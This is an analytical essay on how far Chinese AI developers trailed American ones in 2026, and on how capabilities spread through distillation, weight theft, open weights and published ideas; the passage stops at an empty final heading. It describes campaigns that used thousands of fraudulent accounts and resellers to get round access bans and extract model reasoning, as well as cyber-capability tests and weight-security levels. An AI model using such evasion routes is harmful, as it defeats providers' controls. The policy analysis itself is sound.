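# Short Leads, Rapid Diffusion and First-Mover Incentives in AI

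## How far behind are the followers in late 2026?

Published estimates of how far Chinese AI developers trailed American ones in 2026 range from about five weeks to about eleven months. Most of that spread comes from people using "the gap" to refer to different measurements.

The most common mistake is to confuse two ways of measuring the gap. The backward-looking gap, as the blogger scaling01 (2026) calls it in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, is how long ago the leader had what the follower has today. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach what the leader has today. If a rival soon matches whatever the leader builds, a state should gain little by attacking the rival's project or by rushing to finish first. To judge whether that applies, the state needs the forward-looking number, which measures how long an advantage would last. But that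 number is a forecast, and nearly all published figures are backward-looking. The two numbers agree only while both sides progress at the same steady pace. If the leader makes a sudden jump, the forward-looking gap grows that day but the backward-looking gap doesn't change.

### Matching dates on a common scale

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch sets GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 150. To find the Chinese lag on a given day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model available and calculates how long the United States has had a better one, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. It does this for every day since 2023 and averages the results.

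OpenAI released GPT-4, which scores about 126 on the index, in March 2023. No Chinese model scored higher until May 2024, a lag of 14 months and the longest in the series. The shortest lag is 4 months and the average is 7.

That series ends around December 2025, before any of the Chinese models that people argued about in 2026. The closest thing to an update compares open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. This is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, since almost all the leading Chinese models are open and the American frontier models are closed. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 29 May 2026) reported an average lag of four months since January, compared with three months in Epoch's October 2025 estimate. The open models scored 8 points lower.

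The 8-point gap and the four-month lag do not quite match. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and at that rate 8 points is almost seven months of progress. A likely explanation is that the leaders had sped up. Epoch AI's score for the top American model rose from about 150 in mid-November 2025 to about 159 in late April 2026, well above the usual pace. So a follower four months behind by the calendar could trail in capability by seven months of progress at the usual pace.

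### Government tests

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office, tests AI models on a range of tasks and estimates each model's ability from the results. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. CAISI finds the abilities that best fit all the results and reports them on a scale where a 200-point increase triples a model's odds of solving a given task.

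In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated, on nine benchmarks in cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. V4 performed roughly as well as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old, and CAISI put the lag at eight months.

DeepSeek's own technical report places V4 level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which implies a lag of about two months. The two estimates differ because they rely on different tests. V4 came within six percentage points of GPT-5.5 on each of the public mathematics and science benchmarks. But it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, and 32% to 71% on a set of hard hacking challenges. CAISI's estimate is more believable because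 CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks in advance.

The British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), measured the lag for hacking ability alone in its July 2026 study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It matched each open model to a closed model that performed similarly, then subtracted the release dates. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. UK AISI also tested GLM-5.2 on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. There it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of just under seven months. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On "The Last Ones" it fell short even of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months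 older and not itself at the cyber frontier.

The institute therefore estimates an overall lag of four to seven months. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so this evidence suggests that the followers gained ground. But the comparison covers American progress only up to February. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability the institute had seen. The institute warned that its figures do not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

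### Length of task

The evaluator METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. On this measure, METR found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about level with the frontier of late 2024, a lag of roughly half a year, perhaps a little more. That result is now old and covers none of the 2026 releases.

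Time horizons are still useful for showing that a lag of a few months can be large. scaling01 estimates that the frontier's horizon doubles about every four months. If that holds, a developer with a six-month lead has models that can handle tasks nearly three times as long as its rival's can, and with an eight-month lead, four times as long.

### Percentages on leaderboards

Almost all the figures that suggest near parity are percentages. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University, reports that the gap between the top American and Chinese models has almost completely closed. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) gives the figure behind this, a 2.7% lead for Anthropic's best model in March 2026. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence,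 Bloomberg's research arm, put the Chinese shortfall at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and from 10 to 15% over the year before. By 9 October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned China Daily, put it at around 3%.

None of this contradicts a lag of several months, and CAISI's scale shows why. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 by 460 points, which multiplies the odds of solving any given task by about 12.5. If a task is so easy that GPT-5.5 solves it 99.9% of the time, V4 should solve it 98.8% of the time, and the two look identical. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 should succeed about 7% of the time, though the lag is still eight months. A leaderboard full of questions that every good model can answer will therefore show a gap of a few percent, whatever the lag in months.

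A percentage gap also means little on a scale with no natural zero. Eight ECI points is about 5% of GPT-5.5's score of 158, but if Epoch had set GPT-5 at 50 rather than 150, the same eight points would be 14%. A shrinking percentage shows that Chinese models were gaining ground on that leaderboard, but it can't be converted into a lag in months.

Whether China ever led also depends on the measure. According to Stanford's report, the United States and China have traded first place several times since early 2025, but on Epoch's index every frontier model since 2023 has been American.

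| Source | Method | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Matching dates on the ECI | Best US and Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Matching dates on the ECI | Closed and open models since January 2026 | 4 months, 8 points |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Fitted ability across five domains | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier | About 8 months |
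| UK AISI, July 2026 | Closest match on hacking tests | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models | 4–7 months |
| METR, 2025 models | Length of task at 50% success | Mid-2025 DeepSeek models and the frontier | Roughly half a year |
| Business Today on Stanford, March 2026 | Percentage gap | Top US and Chinese models | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, June 2026 | Percentage gap | Top US and Chinese models | 6% |

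### Did Kimi K3 catch up?

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters whose weights it planned to publish later that month. Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a popular leaderboard (Counterpoint Research, *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 shockwave Chinese dominate open frontier models*, 2026). Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then 37 days old, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then 7 days old, ranked higher.

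Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the next day and suggested that a lead of six to twelve months might have collapsed. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. He was less certain when he told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

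scaling01 worked out the lag on two indices. On the Artificial Analysis index K3 sits between Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, so it trails by 1.2 to 1.6 months. On the ECI a preliminary score of 155.5 puts it between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex from early February and GPT-5.4 Pro from early March. That is 4.4 to 5.3 months.

There are decent reasons to prefer the longer figure as a measure of general ability. The compilers of the Artificial Analysis index set its weights by hand and gave 58% to agent tasks and short coding problems. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks is similarly skewed, with 24 testing vision or agent work and none covering hacking or very long documents. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on thirty of the 35 and Fable 5 on twelve. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, K3 still scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

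Others reached similar numbers by judgment. *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* puts K3 at least four months behind the closed frontier, with a median guess of six. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) noticed a brittleness that suggested to him that Moonshot had tuned K3 to the benchmarks at some cost to its general ability. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he is not a neutral judge, though he also accepted that K3 had narrowed the gap.

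Hacking ability gave the dispute a firmer basis. In May Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put China six to twelve months behind on the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) set that remark beside K3's arrival ten weeks later, implying that K3 had made his estimate out of date. OODA Loop's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* summarized a commentary that took the opposite view and guessed that K3 lacked dangerous cyber skills.

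On 23 July, two government institutes published a joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It included 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs web code inside the Chrome browser. The leading American models achieved the worst outcome for a victim, in which the attacker can run any program on the target machine, on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities. K3 achieved it on none. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leaders and 11 for GLM-5.2.

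The institutes called these results preliminary and did not convert them into a lag in months. The results fit Amodei's claim much better than the headlines. But a follower can be far behind the leader and still cross an important threshold. K3 completed the whole attack path in one of ten attempts, which only four publicly released closed models had done in earlier testing.

So K3 had more or less caught up in coding and agent work, but not in general. The coding progress is important because it directly helps with building the next model. scaling01 places K3 level with Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI experiments run efficiently.

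Later comparisons show how much the date matters. By 15 September K3 had dropped from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis ranking as Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI released new models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). The same month Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* relayed an estimate from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. On 27 November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. That figure is a warning about what may happen, and the October percentage suggests the opposite. As of early December there is little evidence that the gap is widening again, though it may well be.

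### Which way the errors run

If followers train to the benchmark more than leaders do, their scores make them look closer to the leaders than they are. The effect could be as large as six months, the difference between the two-month lag that DeepSeek's results imply and CAISI's figure of eight months. Some of that difference may only reflect which results DeepSeek chose to publish.

If GLM-5.2 is typical, short tests also understate how far behind followers are. It lagged by four months on short tasks and nearly seven on long ones. UK AISI treats the long-task result as weaker evidence because it has fewer long exercises than short tasks and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it cannot keep working effectively for that long.

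The largest distortion probably comes from counting by public release date. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026. The company announced the model on 7 April, and the first public model of about the same strength, Fable 5, came out in June. A comparison of public models in May would therefore have missed Mythos. The post *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* puts Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6 less than two months behind by public release, but about six months behind if Mythos is counted. Chinese companies presumably hold finished models for a while too, so the distortion depends on the difference in delays. The same post guesses that K2.6 came out within a couple of weeks of completion, whereas American companies spend longer on safety testing. If the leading laboratories start keeping more of their best models private, public comparisons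 will understate the lag by more.

Mythos also shows how much the backward-looking and forward-looking lags can differ. K3's backward-looking lag of about five months doesn't take Mythos into account, because K3 scores far below it. For the forward-looking lag, scaling01 extended the trend in Chinese scores and found that it reaches Mythos's level around 7 March 2027. That is eleven months after Mythos was announced, with a range of roughly nine to fourteen months, and a little over a year after Anthropic's staff had the model. A trend line is an unreliable guide to a single release, and extending the steeper trend of Moonshot's own models at the top of the Chinese field would bring the date forward to late December 2026.

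A few errors instead make the followers look further behind than they are. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, which probably makes them look slightly weaker than they are. Hacking tests may also overstate the general lag of a company that trains its models on American models' outputs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so such a company has little of that material to copy, and the institutes switched such safeguards off when they tested the American models.

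K3's preliminary ECI score is also noisy. Its 90% interval is more than four points wide, or nearly four months of progress at the usual rate, so the decimals in these estimates aren't reliable.

The errors mostly make the lag look shorter than it is. Four to eight months is a fair estimate of the backward-looking lag in mid-2026. China would probably have needed longer, perhaps eight months to a year, to match the best American model that existed at the time, though this second estimate relies heavily on one analyst's extrapolation.

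### The lag between American companies

The leading American companies are much closer to one another. Epoch AI scores OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex at 155.9 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 155.3. Both were released on 5 February 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released two weeks later, scores 156.6. The spread among the three equals about five weeks of progress and is well within the margin of error. Meta released a model that matched the February ones about two months later, in April. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, matched an OpenAI model released three months earlier.

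Even after the jump in April 2026, no company led alone for long. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and UK AISI names both as the models that advanced the cyber frontier. The actual gap could be shorter or longer, depending on OpenAI's internal dates.

The nearest rival is different for a laboratory than for a government. A laboratory that fears being overtaken has more reason to watch a competitor in the same city than one in Beijing. A government looks at the best model in each country, and for Washington the nearest foreign rival is months behind. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while in China dozens of companies produce competitive models. Between April and July 2026, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba each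 announced a model aimed at the frontier. If any one of them had dropped out, the Chinese lag would have changed by a few months at most.

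## How do distillation, theft, open weights and published ideas pass capabilities on?

A developer four to eight months behind the frontier can avoid rediscovering everything the leader knows by training its own model on the leader's answers (distillation), stealing the leader's model or methods, downloading open-weight models from other followers, or reading research papers. Stolen weights give the follower the leader's full model, distillation passes on some of that model's skills, and a paper only describes a method. None of these routes supplies the chips a follower needs to use what it gets.

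### What a student model learns from its teacher

In distillation, a "student" model learns from a "teacher" model. The original method, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, needs full access to the teacher. At each step, a language model gives every token (a word or part of a word) a probability of coming next, and the student learns to match all of the teacher's probabilities. Training reduces the sum, over every possible token v, of T(v) × log[T(v)/S(v)], where T and S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities.

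A rival that rents access to a teacher model over the internet usually sees only the token y that the teacher outputs, not the probabilities it assigned to other tokens. The rival can still train its student to reduce −log S(y), which makes the student more likely to write the same text. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that "synthetic data" is a better name for this practice, and that developers everywhere rely on it daily.

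The data can enter training at several points. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. In supervised fine-tuning, it imitates good worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems and gets a reward for each one it solves. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes four ways a rival can use the teacher: to write new training examples, spell out its reasoning step by step, clean errors out of existing data, and grade the student's attempts.

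Distillation helps less with reinforcement learning, because the student has to learn from its own attempts, and generating them takes most of the computing power at that stage. The teacher's examples mainly help the student solve some of the problems to begin with, so that there are successes to reward.

Small students also fall well short of the model they learn from. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's R1 with smaller models trained on its outputs. R1 solved 79.8% of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. A student with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion solved 28.9%. The gap was narrower on the easier MATH benchmark, where R1 scored 97.3% and the smallest student scored 83.9%.

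### The accusations against Chinese developers

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of getting round this with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said it had traced each campaign with high confidence from internet addresses and the technical data attached to requests, and that in Moonshot's case the technical data matched the public profiles of senior staff.

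The three companies sought different capabilities. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers against a checklist. It also collected replies to politically sensitive questions, worded to pass Chinese censorship. Moonshot concentrated on agents, coding and computer vision, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's hidden reasoning. MiniMax focused on coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

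Anthropic made a larger accusation in June, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group. Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges, made through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, to operators affiliated with Alibaba. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day.

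Lambert guessed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. The table applies his guess to all four companies.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5–4 billion |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130–325 billion |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | 290–720 billion |

Everything the first three companies took would have cost roughly $4 million to $10 million at $25 per million tokens, about what Anthropic charged for the output of its best public model in early 2026. By comparison, CNAS puts the cost of a large training run at hundreds of millions of dollars.

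Chinese developers buy access to models from resellers called transfer stations, which spread requests over many accounts and replace any accounts that the provider bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. CNAS found a reseller that lists the cost of bans among its normal operating expenses.

The counts come from Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for tighter limits on chip exports. But other American developers have made similar complaints. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access limits to collect outputs. Google reported a campaign of over 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning. Each company can count only what it detects, so the true volume may be higher.

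The accused companies have said little in public. None of the three had replied when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* covered the February accusations. The Chinese government has given most of the responses. The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026) reported that in July the government insisted the country's AI progress was independent. Chinese regulators took a softer line in talks with American officials in Chengdu the same month. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no commitments.

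Anthropic made new claims on 10 September, accusing Chinese laboratories of sending their own customers' prompts to Claude and passing off the answers as theirs (Free Press Journal, *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, 2026). If this is true, the laboratories were getting realistic prompts as well as good answers, and Lambert considers prompts harder to find. China's Commerce Ministry said that the American government's accusations of industrial-scale distillation had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

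The dispute over Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to trace distillation to a particular model. On 22 July, six days after Moonshot announced K3, the White House official Michael Kratsios accused the company of large-scale distillation from Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers replied that there was no evidence for this (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

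The dates also make a large effect unlikely. Fable 5 came out 37 days before K3, and for about half of that time nobody outside Anthropic could use it, because the Commerce Department placed it under export controls on 12 June and, by Lawfare's account, it was not back until 1 July. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no influence on K3. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one case of someone distilling from a model of that class by August, but the results are more likely to appear in later models.

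The prevalence of distillation in China is less disputed. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. Reuters found that distillation had grown from an academic experiment into routine industrial practice, with software to automate it and specialist staff to prepare the data. In one project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In government documents, officials encourage distillation as a way to get cheap AI into factories, but they don't tell companies to distil American models. An earlier Reuters review, in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI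 models to train defence systems* (2026), found the same practice in more than 80 papers and patents with military uses.

However, many of the teacher models in these documents were old. A February 2026 paper by researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan relied on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released almost two years earlier. The documents are therefore good evidence that Chinese developers distil widely, but weak evidence that they get the newest American capabilities this way.

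### How much of a follower's ability comes from distillation?

One American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

No outsider has measured the effect of distillation. CNAS says this would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing test results doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models do relatively well in science and coding, perhaps because these skills are easy to distil, or perhaps because Chinese companies chose to focus on them to make money.

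CNAS therefore argues from the companies' behavior that distillation is worthwhile, since firms in such a competitive market would be making a remarkable mistake to put this much effort into it otherwise. That is surely right, but when the data costs a few million dollars, a small benefit is enough to make it worthwhile. CNAS also overstates the volume of data. It claims that what the three companies took, even when divided among them, exceeds the 6.4 billion tokens in R1's fine-tuning data by orders of magnitude. An equal split would give each company about 8 to 21 times as much as R1's data, and DeepSeek's actual share was smaller than that dataset.

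DeepSeek's small share fits poorly with the official American view. DeepSeek made the strongest Chinese model that CAISI had tested by April 2026, yet Anthropic accuses it of taking far less than the others, and Lambert expected the effect on its next model to be negligible. MiniMax took nearly 90 times as much and did not overtake DeepSeek. However, DeepSeek may have taken more from other companies' models, as OpenAI alleges.

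CNAS's other main argument is that China has few firms selling expert-written training data, which suggests that its developers rely on American models instead. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, offers a simpler explanation. American laboratories pay human experts to write out their reasoning, through firms such as Scale and Mercor, while Chinese laboratories take similar data from Claude for much less money. China has plenty of experts it could hire. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* likewise predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback, which would hurt the independent laboratories most.

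Beren also points out that DeepSeek trained a version of R1 without any worked examples. That version learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, though less efficiently and with some odd results.

The best estimate is Epoch AI's guess that distillation lets a developer reach a given level of broad ability with several times less computing power. The evidence is patchy. Models distilled from R1 needed several times less pre-training to reach a given score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, but at least hundreds of times less on MATH. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute, outperformed similar models after training on six times fewer tokens, though distillation was only part of its training. Epoch AI doubts that the saving reaches tenfold, whereas Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

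The saving from distillation, whatever its size, is probably shrinking. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, argues that distillation helps most when a model moves into a new field, such as research-level physics, where American laboratories are well ahead. A first batch of worked solutions from the teacher model gets the student model started, but a growing part of the final performance comes from the long stretch of filtering and reinforcement learning that follows. Developers have also often had better results with smaller teachers than with the strongest model.

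Lambert and Beren both work at organizations that distil, so they have some reason to understate its importance, just as Anthropic has reason to overstate it. Their account still fits the evidence better than Anthropic's. Distillation is a cheap shortcut that can save a follower months of work on particular skills, but a follower with good engineers could probably replace it with other methods.

### Stolen weights and stolen methods

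Distillation only works on models that the public can query, but a thief can also take the weights of an unreleased model. The thief gets an exact copy without the developer's filters. The thief initially matches the leader's best capability, but then starts to fall behind again because the weights don't include the training data, code or know-how for building the next model.

A thief also needs chips to run the stolen model. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of Kimi K3, takes up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. An ordinary one-gigabit connection could transfer that in about six hours. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy would need about twenty of them just to hold its parameters, plus more memory to run. A government could get twenty chips without much difficulty, but it would need far more to run hundreds of thousands of copies writing software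 or doing research, as the leader may be doing. With a tenth of the leader's chips, the thief could run roughly a tenth as many copies.

Stolen notes on how a company trains its models or builds its computing clusters take up little space and stay useful for more than one generation of models. But the thief still has to train its own model before it has anything to run, much as Soviet scientists had to build a bomb from the designs their spies brought them.

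The usual yardstick for protecting weights comes from the research institute RAND. Nevo and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, define five security levels by the attackers that each should stop:

- **SL1:** an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000.
- **SL2:** a professional hacker with several weeks and up to $10,000.
- **SL3:** a criminal syndicate or an insider, comparable to ten experts with several months and up to $1 million.
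- **SL4:** a standard operation by a leading state agency, with about a hundred people, a year and up to $10 million.
- **SL5:** a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, with about a thousand people, several years and up to $1 billion.

Nevo and colleagues thought that companies would probably need help from the national security community to reach SL5. SL5 is the relevant level when a lead looks decisive, because a state that believed its rival was about to gain a lasting advantage would be unlikely to limit itself to a standard operation.

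These budgets are from 2024, and AI has since made hacking cheaper. In Anthropic's September report, one group of criminals went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A Russian espionage group used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it. An attacker with an SL3 budget can probably now do some of what used to require an SL4 budget, although defenders have the same tools.

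The documented thefts mostly involve methods or business records. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers while working with Chinese start-ups. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal message forum the year before and taken details of the company's designs, but had not reached the systems that hold its models.

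Two cases from October 2026 follow the same pattern, and nobody reported stolen weights in either. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* reports that on 9 October police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. Such a device could have recorded plans and methods, but OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty.

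eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* describes the other case. The security start-up Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact details, but said the intrusion had not reached model weights or source code and accused Cathedral of exaggerating the risk.

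The best-known unauthorized release of model weights was the leak of Meta's LLaMA in March 2023. Meta had been sharing the model with approved researchers when the weights appeared online.

We can't infer much from all this about how often states steal weights, because a state that managed it would keep quiet and the victim might never find out. The lag in China's public models suggests that nobody has given current American weights to the companies that make them, but an intelligence service could be running stolen weights itself without this affecting the lag.

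### Open weights and the other followers

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can get what a thief would have had to steal, and nobody can take the weights back. The model runs on users' own machines, so the developer can't monitor it, switch it off or find out how many copies exist. By contrast, Anthropic cut off every user when the Commerce Department put Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls in June, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* recounts. It could do that because the models ran only on machines that it or its partners controlled.

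Publishing the weights also weakens the safeguards. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model of release decisions in which skilled users remove the safeguards, so the safeguards deter only casual misuse. It also assigns open release a one-off loss that no later policy can recover, because copied weights can't be recalled.

Open weights mostly help other followers catch up with the first follower. They do little to bring the first follower closer to the leader, because the American frontier models are closed. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, and within months other Chinese laboratories had built on it to release competitive models. If one Chinese company distils Claude and publishes the result, every other company can learn from that model without using an American one.

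American developers also benefit from open models. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used data generated by Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Sequoia notes that this was legal, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid using their models this way.

Recipients of open weights pay nothing for them and can have them within hours. Running the models still costs money, though sometimes not much. In June, Artificial Analysis ranked Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 alongside GPT-5.5, at about a fifth of the running cost. The largest models are harder to run because they can require twenty H200s, which few users have. As with theft, recipients usually don't get the training data or the results of the developer's failed experiments.

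### Published ideas and falling costs

Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army captain and research scientist, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that the main algorithmic advances in AI cross borders quickly and freely, through papers, open models and researchers who change jobs. He calls this "idea fluidity" and contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. The physics of fission has been in textbooks for generations, but only nine countries have built a bomb, because enriched uranium is scarce and governments can control it. AI chips are commercial goods that many countries can buy, so a follower who knows the ideas can put them to use much more easily.

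Ideas can spread without people moving. Almost half of the roughly two hundred researchers credited on DeepSeek's R1 paper had studied only in China.

Dotterrer sometimes overstates the speed. He says replication can take weeks, citing the new variants that hobbyists produced after the LLaMA leak, but they started from Meta's weights. Reproducing a capability from the idea alone takes longer. A small academic team needed about seven months to get close to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. OpenAI showed its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek released its own, R1, four months later.

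OpenAI had published few details and kept o1's reasoning hidden, so DeepSeek can't simply have followed instructions. Epoch AI suggests a "four-minute mile" effect, in which proof that something is possible persuades others to put serious effort into it. Followers can also improve on the original by using less computation. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and speculatively guesses ten times that for o1. If this is right, secrecy about methods gives a leader only a few months, at least for a single large idea that others can recognize from its results.

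Absorbing ideas takes time and computing power, though. A follower has to find out which version of an idea works, and then start a new training run, which Epoch AI supposes might take three months. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying hasn't removed their need for research. Ideas also flow in both directions, since leading American laboratories read DeepSeek's papers.

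Many of these ideas make training cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects that follow when better chips and algorithms reduce the cost of reaching a given level of performance. The access effect is that more developers can afford a capability that only the richest could afford before. The performance effect is that every developer, including the leader, gets more from the same budget. This moves the frontier forward, and whoever spends the most on computing tends to discover new capabilities first.

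To estimate how long the access effect takes by itself, suppose a follower has 1/k of the leader's computing power, budgets stay fixed, and efficiency grows by a factor of g each year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after ln k / ln g years. Dotterrer gives a threefold gain a year from better algorithms, while Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put it at about sixfold. With a tenth of the leader's computing power, the follower would need 25 months at the lower rate and 15 at the higher one. The leader would still be ahead, because its efficiency would also have grown tenfold by then.

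Those waits are much longer than the four to eight months by which Chinese developers lagged in mid-2026, so something else must be shortening the lag. If distillation cut the computing power a follower needs by a factor of three, in line with Epoch AI's guess, the wait would fall to 13 months at the lower rate and 8 at the higher. That makes distillation look more important than Lambert and Beren think, but the calculation leaves out growth in followers' budgets. Leaders and followers also differ less in the computing power they use for a single training run than in total spending. Either factor could explain the short lag without much distillation.

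### Several channels at once

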